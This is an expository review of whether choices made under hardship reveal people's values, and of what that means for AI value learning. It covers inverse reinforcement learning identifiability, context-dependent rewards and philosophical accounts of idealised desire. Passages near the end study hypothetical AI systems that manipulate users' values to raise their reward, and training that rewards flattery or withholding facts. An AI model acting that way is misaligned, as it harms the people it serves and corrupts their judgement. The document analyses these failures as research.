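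Suppose a flood raises everyone's concern for security by 0.15 standard deviations, and scores also vary as much as they did in Italy. About 58 per cent of people would then score higher after the flood, and 42 per cent lower. Researchers could detect the average change by surveying a few hundred people, because most of the random movements cancel out, but someone who followed a single household could not tell whether its values had changed.

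Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies and found that values changed by 0.28 to 0.46 standard deviations with the passage of time alone, depending on the group of values. The averages across all the studies were similar, at 0.30 to 0.40. War and regional economic events had much larger effects on conservation values (0.94 and 0.79), but these figures come from only three and two samples, respectively.

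The figure of 0.79 is hard to believe. The review appears to include the European study of the financial crisis, in which each of the three conservation values rose by 0.08 or less. Every average in the review is also positive, even for values that should move in opposite directions. Pop and David seem to have averaged the size of changes, ignoring their direction. If so, random variation would look like change, which may be why time seemed to matter so much in the review while Australians' values were stable for three years.

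Dropout makes all these panels harder to interpret. The Polish study started with 1,161 people, whose average age was 45, and ended with 215, whose average age was 55. The Guatemalan panel lost 41 per cent of its households, and the Australian one lost 38 per cent of its members between April and the end of 2020. Because researchers compare the remaining people with their own earlier answers, dropout can't make a stable person appear to change. But it can hide change, since the families hit hardest may be the most likely to move away, lose their phone or have no time for a survey. Castillo and Hernandez got similar results when they included every household interviewed each year, which is reassuring, but nobody knows how much trust the missing families had after they stopped answering.

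## What can be inferred about values from behaviour: the formal results

A value learner observes only what people do, which depends on their beliefs, their options and how reliably they choose, as well as on their values. Since the 1990s, economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about when a learner can recover values from behaviour. These theorems concern identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. If it wouldn't, more data of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity.

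Rawat and Rust explain the difficulty by counting unknowns. Suppose a household's rice store can be full, low or nearly empty, and each week the household either shares some rice or keeps it all. Watching the household forever would reveal only its chance of sharing at each of the three levels. Those three numbers can't determine the nineteen unknowns behind its choices: six for how much it values each action at each level, twelve for what it expects to happen next, and one for its patience.

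### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot infer what people want by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour if it doesn't know how rational they are.

They described a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Consider a household that shares in good years and stops after a flood. Most people would say that it cares about its neighbours but ran short. These explanations fit its behaviour equally well:

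- It values nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- It is perfectly rational, and what it values is sharing in good years and not sharing after floods.
- It always does what it values least, and it hates sharing in good years and not sharing after floods.
- It wants its neighbours to go hungry, but its planning is so backwards that it acts just like a household that cares about them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The first three explanations in the list add only a line or two to that program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The last one is the common-sense explanation with both the values and the planner reversed, which makes it barely longer than the original.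 A learner therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the household loves its neighbours or hates them.

The common-sense explanation is probably longer than the first three, because it has to specify which biases people have and how strong they are. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offered this part of the argument only as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation.

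More observations don't solve the problem, because the argument already assumes that the learner can predict the household's behaviour perfectly. A strange planner that fits the household's behaviour in one environment can also fit it in a new one. The learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to value or how they tend to go wrong, and it can't get these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions". People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

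The argument applies to a learner that assumes almost nothing, so it doesn't rule out learning values. Some researchers have since tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, but Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this ran into significant practical difficulties. Most later theorems instead assume a particular model of how people choose and show what behaviour would reveal if that model were right.

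### Mistaking unreliable choices for weaker values

The usual model is the one that explained the kidney decisions, with a number added for reliability. If a woman values sharing by D more than keeping, her chance of sharing is

1/(1 + exp(−bD))

where b is her choice reliability. If b is zero, she might as well toss a coin. If b is very large, she almost always does what she values more.

Suppose D is 1 and b is 2, so she shares 88 per cent of the time. The stress of a flood then lowers b to 1, and she shares 73 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes b is still 2 will infer that D has fallen to 0.5, and so that she values sharing half as much as before, even though D is still 1.

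More observations of her sharing can't correct the mistake, because her behaviour depends only on the product of b and D. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that a highly rational player with little at stake looks the same as a highly irrational one with a lot at stake.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that a learner can separate reliability from values if it puts the values on a fixed scale and the choices vary enough. Suppose the woman also chooses between a large and a small sack of rice at the same price, and values the large one 1.5 more than the small one. With her reliability, b, at 2, she picks the large sack 95 per cent of the time. If stress lowers b to 1, this falls to 82 per cent, but if she only cares less about her neighbours, it stays at 95 per cent.

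But a flood may also make rice more valuable. If the large sack is now worth 3 more to her, she picks it 95 per cent of the time even with b at 1. These choices would be unchanged, so the learner would infer that she was as reliable as ever. It would correctly conclude that sharing now matters less to her relative to rice, but would misidentify the reason. To measure reliability under hardship, a learner needs choices between things whose value hardship doesn't change, so choices about food are poorly suited.

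*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying b between human judgements according to how reliable each is likely to be. The learner then has to estimate reliability from something other than the judgements themselves. It is unclear how often this matters under hardship, since the lean-season experiments found little sign that people's choices became more random.

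### Why one environment is not enough

Even if the learner knows that b is 2, a single set of conditions can leave a household's values ambiguous. Suppose the household values the act of sharing at v and having food in store next month at f, and that sharing raises its risk of running out by r. The advantage of sharing over keeping is

D = v − rf

In a good year, r is 0.2 and the household shares 88 per cent of the time, so D is 1. That fits a household with v = 1 and f = 0, which doesn't care about its store at all, but it also fits one with v = 2 and f = 5, which worries about its store a great deal. More data from good years wouldn't show which is right.

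Now suppose that r is 0.6 in a hard year and the household shares 73 per cent of the time, so D is 0.5. The learner has two equations:

v − 0.2f = 1

v − 0.6f = 0.5

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.4f = 0.5, so f is 1.25 and v is also 1.25. The learner can then predict what the household would do in a famine where sharing would make it certain to run out. With r at 1, D is 0, so the household would share half the time. The two candidates from the good year would have given predictions of 88 per cent and less than 1 per cent.

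In computer science, an environment's dynamics are the rules that determine what each action leads to. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing someone under two sufficiently different dynamics can identify the reward function, except for a constant added to every reward, which is harmless here.

The two environments have to differ enough to be useful in practice. If r were 0.22 in the hard year, the household would share 87.5 per cent of the time instead of 88.1, and detecting that difference reliably would take tens of thousands of observations.

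A learner that has seen only one environment has no such protection. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models can't guarantee that a reward function learned under one set of dynamics will lead to the right behaviour under another, however similar the two are. Some predictions are still safe. If r is 0.2 again next year, every candidate that fits the good year predicts the same amount of sharing. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that a learner can also make certain predictions about new conditions without identifying the full reward function.

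### Choosing which environments to learn from

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied how a person can best teach a reward function to a machine. They found that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity, and that other environments can remove different parts of it. Their method first picks environments that complement one another, then informative feedback within them that takes little effort to give. With the same feedback budget, it performed better in new environments than teaching that spread feedback evenly.

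The best kind of feedback depended on how much was available. With only five pieces, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most, because each one implies that the person preferred it to many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, asking people to compare two courses of events worked best. Comparisons can also cover events that nobody would choose to demonstrate.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how quickly a learner can improve if it chooses the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. They use the term "identifiable subspace" for the part of the reward function that demonstrations in an environment can reveal. In the household example, a good year reveals only the combination v − 0.2f and a hard year reveals only v − 0.6f, but together they reveal both v and f.

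The method has two phases. The learner first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward function. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. Villin and colleagues proved that, after the first phase, the guaranteed limit on the worst loss from acting on the learned values shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available, although having more lengthens the first phase.

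The guarantee also extends to new environments, but with an extra error if behaviour there depends on parts of the reward function that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in the available environments can't remove this error. A learner trained only on good years could therefore fail in a famine, no matter how many good years its training data covered.

In tests with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its environments did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through them did after 100. The learner that chose skipped the method's first phase, which the proof requires. The full method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that no reachable square is better than any other. People who can't get what they want may likewise reveal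 something about their values, although the experts in these tests were simulations that obeyed the model exactly.

### When hardship changes more than the circumstances

These results support combining data from times of plenty and times of hardship, as long as only the circumstances differ. The table lists the assumptions Villin and colleagues make and how hardship might violate them.

| Assumption | How hardship might break it |
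|---|---|
| The person has the same values in every environment | A family may come to care more or less about its neighbours |
| The learner knows how reliably the person chooses | Hunger, fear or exhaustion may make choices less reliable |
| The learner and the person both know what each action leads to | People may misjudge how long a shortage will last |
| The learner knows which actions are possible | A flooded road may prevent a gift |
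| The learner knows which features of a situation matter to the person | Fear of theft may matter only when food is short |

The first two assumptions are the most important for the question of whether values are stable. The household shared 88 per cent of the time in the good year and 73 per cent in the hard year. At least three explanations fit both figures exactly:

| What changed in the hard year | Good year | Hard year | Sharing predicted in a famine |
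|---|---|---|---|
| Only the risk of running out | v = 1.25, f = 1.25, b = 2 | v = 1.25, f = 1.25, b = 2 | 50% |
| Reliability also fell | v = 1, f = 0, b = 2 | v = 1, f = 0, b = 1 | 73% |
| Concern for neighbours also fell | v = 1, f = 0, b = 2 | v = 0.5, f = 0, b = 2 | 73% |

The predictions assume that reliability and concern would be the same in a famine as in the hard year. A learner that assumes both are always fixed will pick the explanation in the top row. If the household were stable, the hard-year data would complete the learner's knowledge of it. But if the household had actually become less reliable, the learner would wrongly infer that it fears running out, and would predict too little sharing in a famine.

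Observing a famine would test the assumption. If the household still shared 73 per cent of the time, the learner could rule out the explanation in which only the risk changed. But it couldn't tell lower reliability from weaker concern, because both would produce the same sharing. If v can take a new value in every environment, each environment adds an unknown, so observing more of them doesn't let the learner identify v. The same problem arises in the giving model when w varies freely with income.

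Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) relax some of these assumptions in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They let the old and new environments differ in their dynamics, in how heavily the future is discounted and in how random the choices are, but they treat the discounting and randomness as known and still require the same reward function in both. Villin and colleagues also extend their results to experts who depart from the model, for instance because the learner has assumed the wrong reliability. The extra error is then proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour under the model.

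### How much harm a wrong assumption does

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which mistakes about human choice still let a learner rank every course of action correctly. A learner that uses the usual model of choice can do so if its only mistake is to assume the same wrong reliability, b, throughout. For example, a learner that takes b to be 4 when it is really 2 will halve all its estimates of value but keep them in the same order. Any other kind of mistake can make the ranking wrong, including treating b as constant when it is lower for hungry people.

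The learner can still identify the best action in the environment it observed, provided that people choose the best action more often than any other. The woman who shares 73 per cent of the time meets this condition, so the learner can infer that she prefers sharing to keeping. But it may go wrong in a new situation where sharing also means giving up something else she values. If she values that thing at 0.7, she would still prefer to share, because D is 1. A learner that estimates D at 0.5 would advise her not to.

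Mistakes about dynamics or patience are more dangerous. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that such mistakes could lead a learner to the wrong best action, but supposed that small mistakes would have small effects. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that this is not guaranteed. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small mistake produces a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one.

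In the household example, suppose again that r is 0.2 in the good year and 0.22 in the hard one, but the learner thinks it is 0.21 in the hard year. The true value of f is 1.25, but the learner will estimate 2.5. An error of one percentage point doubles the estimate because the learner divides by the small difference between the two values of r.

These results describe the worst case across reward functions of almost any form, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate point out that ruling out implausible reward functions might remove some of the worst cases, but only if the true reward function isn't ruled out too. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors and a better model reduced them. Researchers therefore have a reason to improve their models of how hungry or frightened people choose, even if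 no model will be perfect.

Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about which actions were available can be catastrophic. If a learner has no data showing that a road has flooded, it may infer that a family who failed to deliver rice was indifferent.

### Separating values from beliefs

Economists face a similar problem with beliefs. Suppose a family is deciding how much rice to store in case of a flood. If it thinks the chance of a flood is 10 per cent and a stored sack would be worth 20 to it in a flood, the expected benefit of the sack is 2. If it thinks the chance is 20 per cent and the sack would be worth 10, the expected benefit is also 2. The family would make the same decision in both cases, whatever rice costs today.

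Economists call utility state-dependent if the value of something depends on conditions, as the value of a sack of rice to a family depends on whether there is a flood. If the rice were worth the same either way, the family's choices could reveal how likely it thinks a flood is. But when utility is state-dependent, a change in belief can exactly offset a change in value, and choices alone can't separate them. So if the family starts hoarding rice after a flood, it may expect more floods, or it may have learned how much it values food during one.

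The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It is reasonable for a commuter who drives the same route every day, but less so for a family going through its first flood.

Suppose that in the hard year the household estimated r at 0.6, but aid was on its way and the true figure was 0.3. A learner that assumed the household's beliefs were accurate would use 0.3, and would estimate f at 5 and v at 2. It would predict that the household would almost never share in a famine, but the household would actually share half the time.

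Researchers can sometimes work in the other direction, assuming what people value and inferring what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Their choices of where to serve therefore reveal how likely they think each serve is to succeed. Researchers have no comparable agreement about what a family wants in a famine, so they can't infer the family's beliefs from its choices in the same way.

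Leaving something out of the model can have the same effect as getting beliefs wrong. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward function may include the effects of beliefs or constraints that the researchers left out. The observer who ignored subsistence in the giving model made this mistake.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people what they expect. If a family says how likely it thinks another flood is, a researcher can use the amount of food it stores to estimate how much it would value food during a flood. That estimate is only as reliable as the family's answer, and people who have just lived through a flood may find it hard to put a number on the chance of another.

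## How value-learning systems handle behaviour that varies with conditions

Behaviour alone can't distinguish a change in values from a change in circumstances, so the designer of a value learner has to decide in advance which of them may vary. That decision largely determines what the system infers about a household that gives its neighbours less rice after a flood. The table lists five options.

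| What the builder assumes | What the system infers when the household shares less |
|---|---|
| Values and choice reliability are both fixed | It never valued sharing as much as its good years suggested |
| Values are fixed, and the model includes resources and needs | It has less to spare |
| Preferences are fixed, but context changes how much each feature of a situation matters | The state of its own food store now matters more |
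| Each condition has its own values | It has one set of values for ordinary years and another for floods |
| Values change over time | It has come to care less, and may change again |

### Fixed values, with fixed or varying mistakes

Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the simplest assumption, that both values and reliability are fixed. Suppose a household shares food 88 per cent of the time in a good year and 73 per cent in a hard one, and the learner knows nothing about the household's food supply. With equal amounts of data from each year, the learner would fit the average, 80.5 per cent, which matches neither year. With reliability set at 2, it would infer that sharing is worth 0.71 more to the household than keeping.

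Builders can relax this assumption by letting people's mistakes vary while their values stay the same. For example, time pressure can make people plan less far ahead. Suppose a household loses 1 by sharing now, and its neighbours give it help worth 0.5 in each of the next four months in return. If it looks four months ahead, it expects to gain 1 overall and shares 88 per cent of the time. If hunger makes it look only one month ahead, it expects to lose 0.5 and shares 27 per cent of the time, even though it values food and help exactly as before.

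*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for behaviour that varies with conditions. It learns a single reward function and several rules for acting, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps. It then estimates how much each rule contributes in each situation. The researchers tested it on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

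| Share of actions predicted correctly | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, which assumes unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 62% | 68% |
| Foresight varies from moment to moment | 65% | 72% |
| Copying people's actions without learning a reward | 69% | 79% |

The standard and new algorithms produced similar reward functions, with correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, so the improvement seems to come mostly from better modelling of how people plan. Copying people's behaviour predicted their actions best, but it produces no reward function to apply when conditions change. Neither task involved a shortage. For overtaking, estimates of how foresight changed near other cars also agreed poorly between training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest testing their measure by putting people under time pressure. Researchers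 could also test it on people who have skipped a meal.

A household may also make mistakes because it has never been through a flood and doesn't know how little food it can live on. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning depends on how that person learns.

A "no-regret" learner is someone whose average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. An observer may learn only which action is best for such a person, not how much better it is. If a family soon settles on keeping all its rice, it may strongly prefer keeping, or it may be indifferent between keeping and sharing. By contrast, some people keep making occasional mistakes but make serious ones less often. An observer can then infer how much they value each option from how often they choose it, and their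 early confusion matters less as observations accumulate. This result assumes that the observer knows how reliable the person is and that the person eventually learns the truth, but a three-month shortage may end before a family has learned much.

### Modelling resources and needs

The giving model treats values as fixed and attributes smaller gifts to income and subsistence needs. A learner that uses a model like this has to find out what people have and what they need.

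*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that sorts people into groups by their behaviour, learns what each group cares about, and infers constraints that everyone shares. If every household on a street stopped taking rice across the river after a flood, the algorithm might infer that the bridge was out. But it might infer the same thing if they had all turned against the people on the other side. It could also mistake a constraint on one household, such as a ruined food store, for a difference in what that household wants.

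To model needs, builders could borrow from a theory of animal motivation that *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews. In its basic form, an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal state. A bowl of rice is therefore worth much more to a hungry person than to a full one, though both have the same goal. The review suggests extending the theory to human motives beyond bodily needs. A value learner based on this theory would have to estimate how hungry people are as well as observe what they do.

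In one experiment, an artificial agent's priorities shifted while its goal stayed fixed. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, trained a program to pursue any mixture of energy, safety and achievement in a simulated grid world. A second program chose the mixture from moment to moment and was rewarded only for survival. The agent's priorities shifted as conditions changed, and it survived better than agents with fixed priorities. An observer who saw only the priorities might conclude that the agent's values kept changing. People may not work this way, but a value learner should allow for the possibility before inferring that a hungry family has new values.

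### Fixed preferences whose features matter more in some contexts

A robot arm can safely pass close to a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. A learner that treats these as separate tasks has to learn two reward functions. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) instead assume that the person cares about safety equally in both cases, and that heat changes only how important it is to keep a distance from the stove.

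One method first learns how context affects a feature, such as distance from the stove. It shows the user two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects that feature. The user can also answer that they are equal, as they would be if both stoves were cold. The method uses these answers to adjust the feature, so that every distance from a cold stove gets the same score. The user then compares whole situations, so the method can learn how much weight to give each adjusted feature.

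In tests with simulated users, the method was up to 15 per cent more accurate than rival methods when it had only five or ten of these overall comparisons. It also needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. However, the researchers gave the simulated users fixed weights on features that varied with context, which is what the method assumes. The tests therefore can't show whether real people's preferences have this structure.

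Twelve people then taught the method how far a robot carrying a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove. Each answered 100 questions about each distance and rated versions that had learned from the first 25, the first 50 or all of them. They preferred all of these to a version that ignored context, and ratings levelled off after 50 questions. Six participants had similar views about how the utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and the other six had five different views between them. The study showed that people can teach a robot how context matters to them, but it did not test whether their underlying preferences stayed the same.

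For the household, the relevant features might be its neighbours' welfare and its own food security. Giving away a bowl of rice barely reduces its food security in a good year but reduces it a lot after a flood. A learner could therefore keep the weights on both features fixed and still predict less sharing after the flood.

From choices alone, a learner can infer only the product of the weight and the feature, just as it can infer only the product of reliability and value. The questions about single features could help. A family can say in which of two situations its food supply is safer without revealing how much it cares about its neighbours, so its answer gives the learner separate evidence about the feature.

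### Separate values for each condition

Some algorithms infer several reward functions from one individual's behaviour. Researchers have tested them on ten water-deprived mice that explored a 127-point maze in the dark for seven hours. The mice could drink in only one place, and at most once every 90 seconds. A single fixed reward function poorly explains why a mouse heads for the water and then goes home.

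*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that divides a record of a mouse's movements into stretches with different goals and learns a reward function for each goal. It assumes that the mouse switches goals suddenly, and it predicted mice's movements better than an earlier algorithm that let goals blend gradually into one another. The sudden switches may not account for the whole improvement, because the new algorithm also did better in a simulated test where both methods allowed only one goal.

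This algorithm assumes that the next goal depends only on the current one, so it can't represent thirst or tiredness building up. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, added a small neural network that tracks what has happened so far. In the maze, their method found three goals: seeking water, going home and exploring. They also simulated an agent that became 15 percentage points more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier, up to a limit of 90 per cent. The method detected the switch without data on the number of hits. A family might likewise keep sharing through several bad months and then stop, though nothing unusual happened in the last one.

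The number of goals is partly the researchers' choice. Predictions for the maze kept improving as Sheng and colleagues allowed more goals, and they chose three partly to compare their results with earlier work. All ten mice were short of water, so the results can't show how their goals would differ if water were plentiful. A model of the mouse's needs could explain much of the same behaviour with one goal, since water is worth less to a mouse that has just drunk.

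A learner could fit the household's behaviour in both ordinary years and floods with a separate reward function for each. But it would have no way to choose between them in a famine. It would also record a change in values whenever the price of rice rose enough to reduce sharing.

### Values that change over time

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that if values can change at any moment, ambiguity can arise at every step. It therefore looks for reward functions that explain the behaviour with as few switches as possible. For the household, this might mean one change at the flood and another at recovery. That is more plausible than a change every week, but the learner would still be wrong to infer any change in values if the family had only run short of rice.

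Even a learner that tracks values perfectly has to decide which ones to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change, partly because of what an AI system does. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would score the first one −100, but seeing it would convert him, and he would then score each further one +100. A system that maximises the total of the scores he gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later scores outweigh the first.

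The researchers compared eight definitions of what it would mean to serve such a person. The table applies five of them to an assistant that manages the household's food.

| What the assistant maximises | What could go wrong after a flood |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | It persuades the family not to care about its neighbours, because the family is then easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by the family's original values | It keeps giving rice away after the family has good reason to stop |
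| Satisfaction by the family's final values | It changes the family's values by any means that leave the family satisfied at the end |
| Satisfaction by the values the family would have had without the assistant | It goes along with growing suspicion that it could have helped the family overcome |
| Only outcomes that the family would prefer to inaction under all its possible values | It may do nothing |

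Carroll and colleagues found that all eight either encouraged unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant that kept a running average of that person's values. Certain values worked best in each set of conditions. People's values moved towards these, towards their neighbours' values and towards the assistant's estimate. Because the estimate averaged past values, it pulled people back towards what they used to value.

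When the researchers suddenly changed the conditions, people with more influential assistants took longer to adapt. After an extreme change, people with weakly influential assistants soon recovered, but those with strongly influential ones stayed stuck. They also kept using the assistants, which still agreed with them. If conditions change steadily instead, people's values lag behind by

speed of change × (α + λ)/(λc)

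where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly its estimate updates and c is how quickly people adapt by themselves. With the researchers' usual settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, c = 0.05), the lag is 40 times the speed of change, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces it to 24.

The simulation assumes that assistants pull people towards the past, so, as expected, people change more slowly when the pull is stronger. Its sudden changes are also lasting, whereas floods recede. If an assistant updates monthly and a family stops sharing for three months, the estimate moves 27 per cent of the way to the family's flood-time behaviour when λ is 0.1, and 88 per cent when λ is 0.5. At the start of the recovery, the assistant with the higher λ would estimate that the family hardly shares.

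If a value learner seems to detect a change in someone's values, its own advice might have caused that change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that acting on a preference can alter it, most often when the preference was initially weak or uncertain. If a family is unsure what it owes its neighbours and follows an assistant's advice to keep its rice, it may come to care less about them.

### When a value and a habit come apart

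All these approaches need a way to tell a value from the habits that usually go with it. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of these doctors also practise family medicine. An assistant could infer that the patient wants to make informed decisions, or only that the patient likes family doctors.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by showing them 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always preferred one combination of a value and a surface feature to another. For example, the user might always prefer avoiding harm in formal language to justice in informal language. The researchers then swapped the surface features, so the model had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the surface feature.

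Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the underlying value only 30 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Longer lists of examples did not help. Telling models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33 per cent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Models were good at matching options to values when the researchers named the values, so they seem to struggle to work out which value lies behind a set of choices.

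The examples support both predictions equally, so a low score is not exactly a mistake. Values and surface features rarely line up so perfectly in real life. The models learned only from examples in the prompt, which did not change their parameters, so training them on such choices might produce different results. Newer models may also do better.

A system that learned values only from comfortable conditions could fail in the same way, though this is an inference because the benchmark did not test scarcity. If it had learned only the household's habit of giving rice, it might advise a family to give away food its children need, or infer that a family that stopped giving rice had stopped caring. Examples from hard years could help if they included families who had stopped giving rice but still helped in other ways.

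### Text and ratings as evidence

Language models first learn by predicting text, so they learn what people write about hardship, which can differ from what people do. Newspapers exaggerated the violence after Hurricane Katrina, and Turnbull's account of the starving Ik became famous long before other researchers corrected it. Training text may include both the original claims and the corrections, but training a model to predict text does not favour the corrections. The model may also pick up the old belief that poverty makes people dishonest. It might then attribute a drop in sharing to selfishness when the family had run out of food, or advise a relief agency to delay food deliveries until guards arrive.

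Researchers can measure how far a model has absorbed these beliefs. They could ask it how many households are looted after a typical tornado or flood, then compare its answer with surveys of residents. They could also describe two families who refuse to share, one rich and one poor, and ask the model why each refuses. The descriptions should say that both families have the same amount to spare, because otherwise the model would have a good reason to explain their behaviour differently.

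Ratings may reflect the conditions in which people give them. A well-fed rater can approve of an answer that urges a hungry family to share, without giving up anything himself. A rater who is tired or worried about money may overlook part of an answer. Hunger made people behave somewhat less ethically in laboratory experiments, but those people were mostly deciding about their own gains. Hunger could have a much smaller effect on how people judge advice to others.

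Keswani and colleagues, who studied the repeated kidney decisions, argue that a system should adopt a rater's new view if the rater reached it by thinking more carefully, but perhaps not if the rater has stopped considering all the information. To help distinguish these cases, developers could record how long each person had been working and ask the same person to rate some answers both early and late in a shift.

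An answer may also influence raters before they judge it. Carroll and colleagues warn that training on such ratings can reward flattery, false authority or leaving out inconvenient facts. If a rater believes that disaster victims usually turn on one another, he may rate a chatbot that agrees with him higher than one that corrects him.

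## Whether choices made under hardship show what people value

Choosing which of a person's changing values to serve is a philosophical problem as well as a technical one. In one hypothetical case, a flooded town is running out of medicine, and a father buys the last six courses of antibiotics in the pharmacy, although his daughter is well. Two days later, he wades into a flooded street to save a stranger and nearly drowns. Within a month, the pharmacy has restocked, the six courses are still in his cupboard, and he is ashamed of buying them.

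If a man hoards during a shortage, the hoarding might show how little he cares about his neighbours, or only how fear affected him. Philosophers disagree about cases like this because they have different views on which of a person's conflicting wants determine what that person values.

### Crisis as a test of character

The idea that danger reveals character is at least as old as the Roman poet Lucretius, who advised judging a man when he is in danger, because the mask comes off then. Torgler gave a similar reason for studying shipwrecks.

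The best argument for this view is that good intentions require no sacrifice in ordinary times. A man with a full medicine cupboard may sincerely believe that he would share in a shortage, partly because the belief is flattering, but only a shortage tests it. Similarly, no survey could have established that this father would risk his life for a stranger.

But he did both things in the same week, so the crisis seems to have shown that he is both selfish and selfless. A defender could reply that he puts his daughter above his neighbours and a drowning man above himself. Those values are coherent, but nobody could have worked them out from the hoarding alone.

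Pressure itself also has a large effect on what people do. For *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in the greatest hurry. Darley and Batson had assigned the students to these conditions at random, so differences in character are unlikely to explain such a large gap. They suggested that some of the hurried students were torn between the man in the doorway and the person waiting for them. The experiment gives no reason to think that the hurried students showed their true values and the others did not.

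### Calm reflection as the authority

Other philosophers trust the father's later judgement. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. If the father thought the shortage would last a year, and would have stopped wanting six courses on learning that it would last a month, his desire was irrational in Brandt's sense.

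Peter Railton refined this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton asked what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, rather than what the informed Lonnie would want for himself. The answer is clear fluids. Similarly, a father who knew everything would know that his daughter would stay well, so he would want no antibiotics for himself. If he were advising a father who couldn't know that, he might suggest taking one course and leaving five.

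Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to the question of what a superintelligent AI should do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition." He proposed that the AI act on humanity's combined volition, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed.

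In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified once his hatred faded. The father's case looks similar, with fear in place of hatred.

This view is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about what they want. When the father says "I wasn't thinking", he is asking others to treat his shame as a better guide to his values than what he bought.

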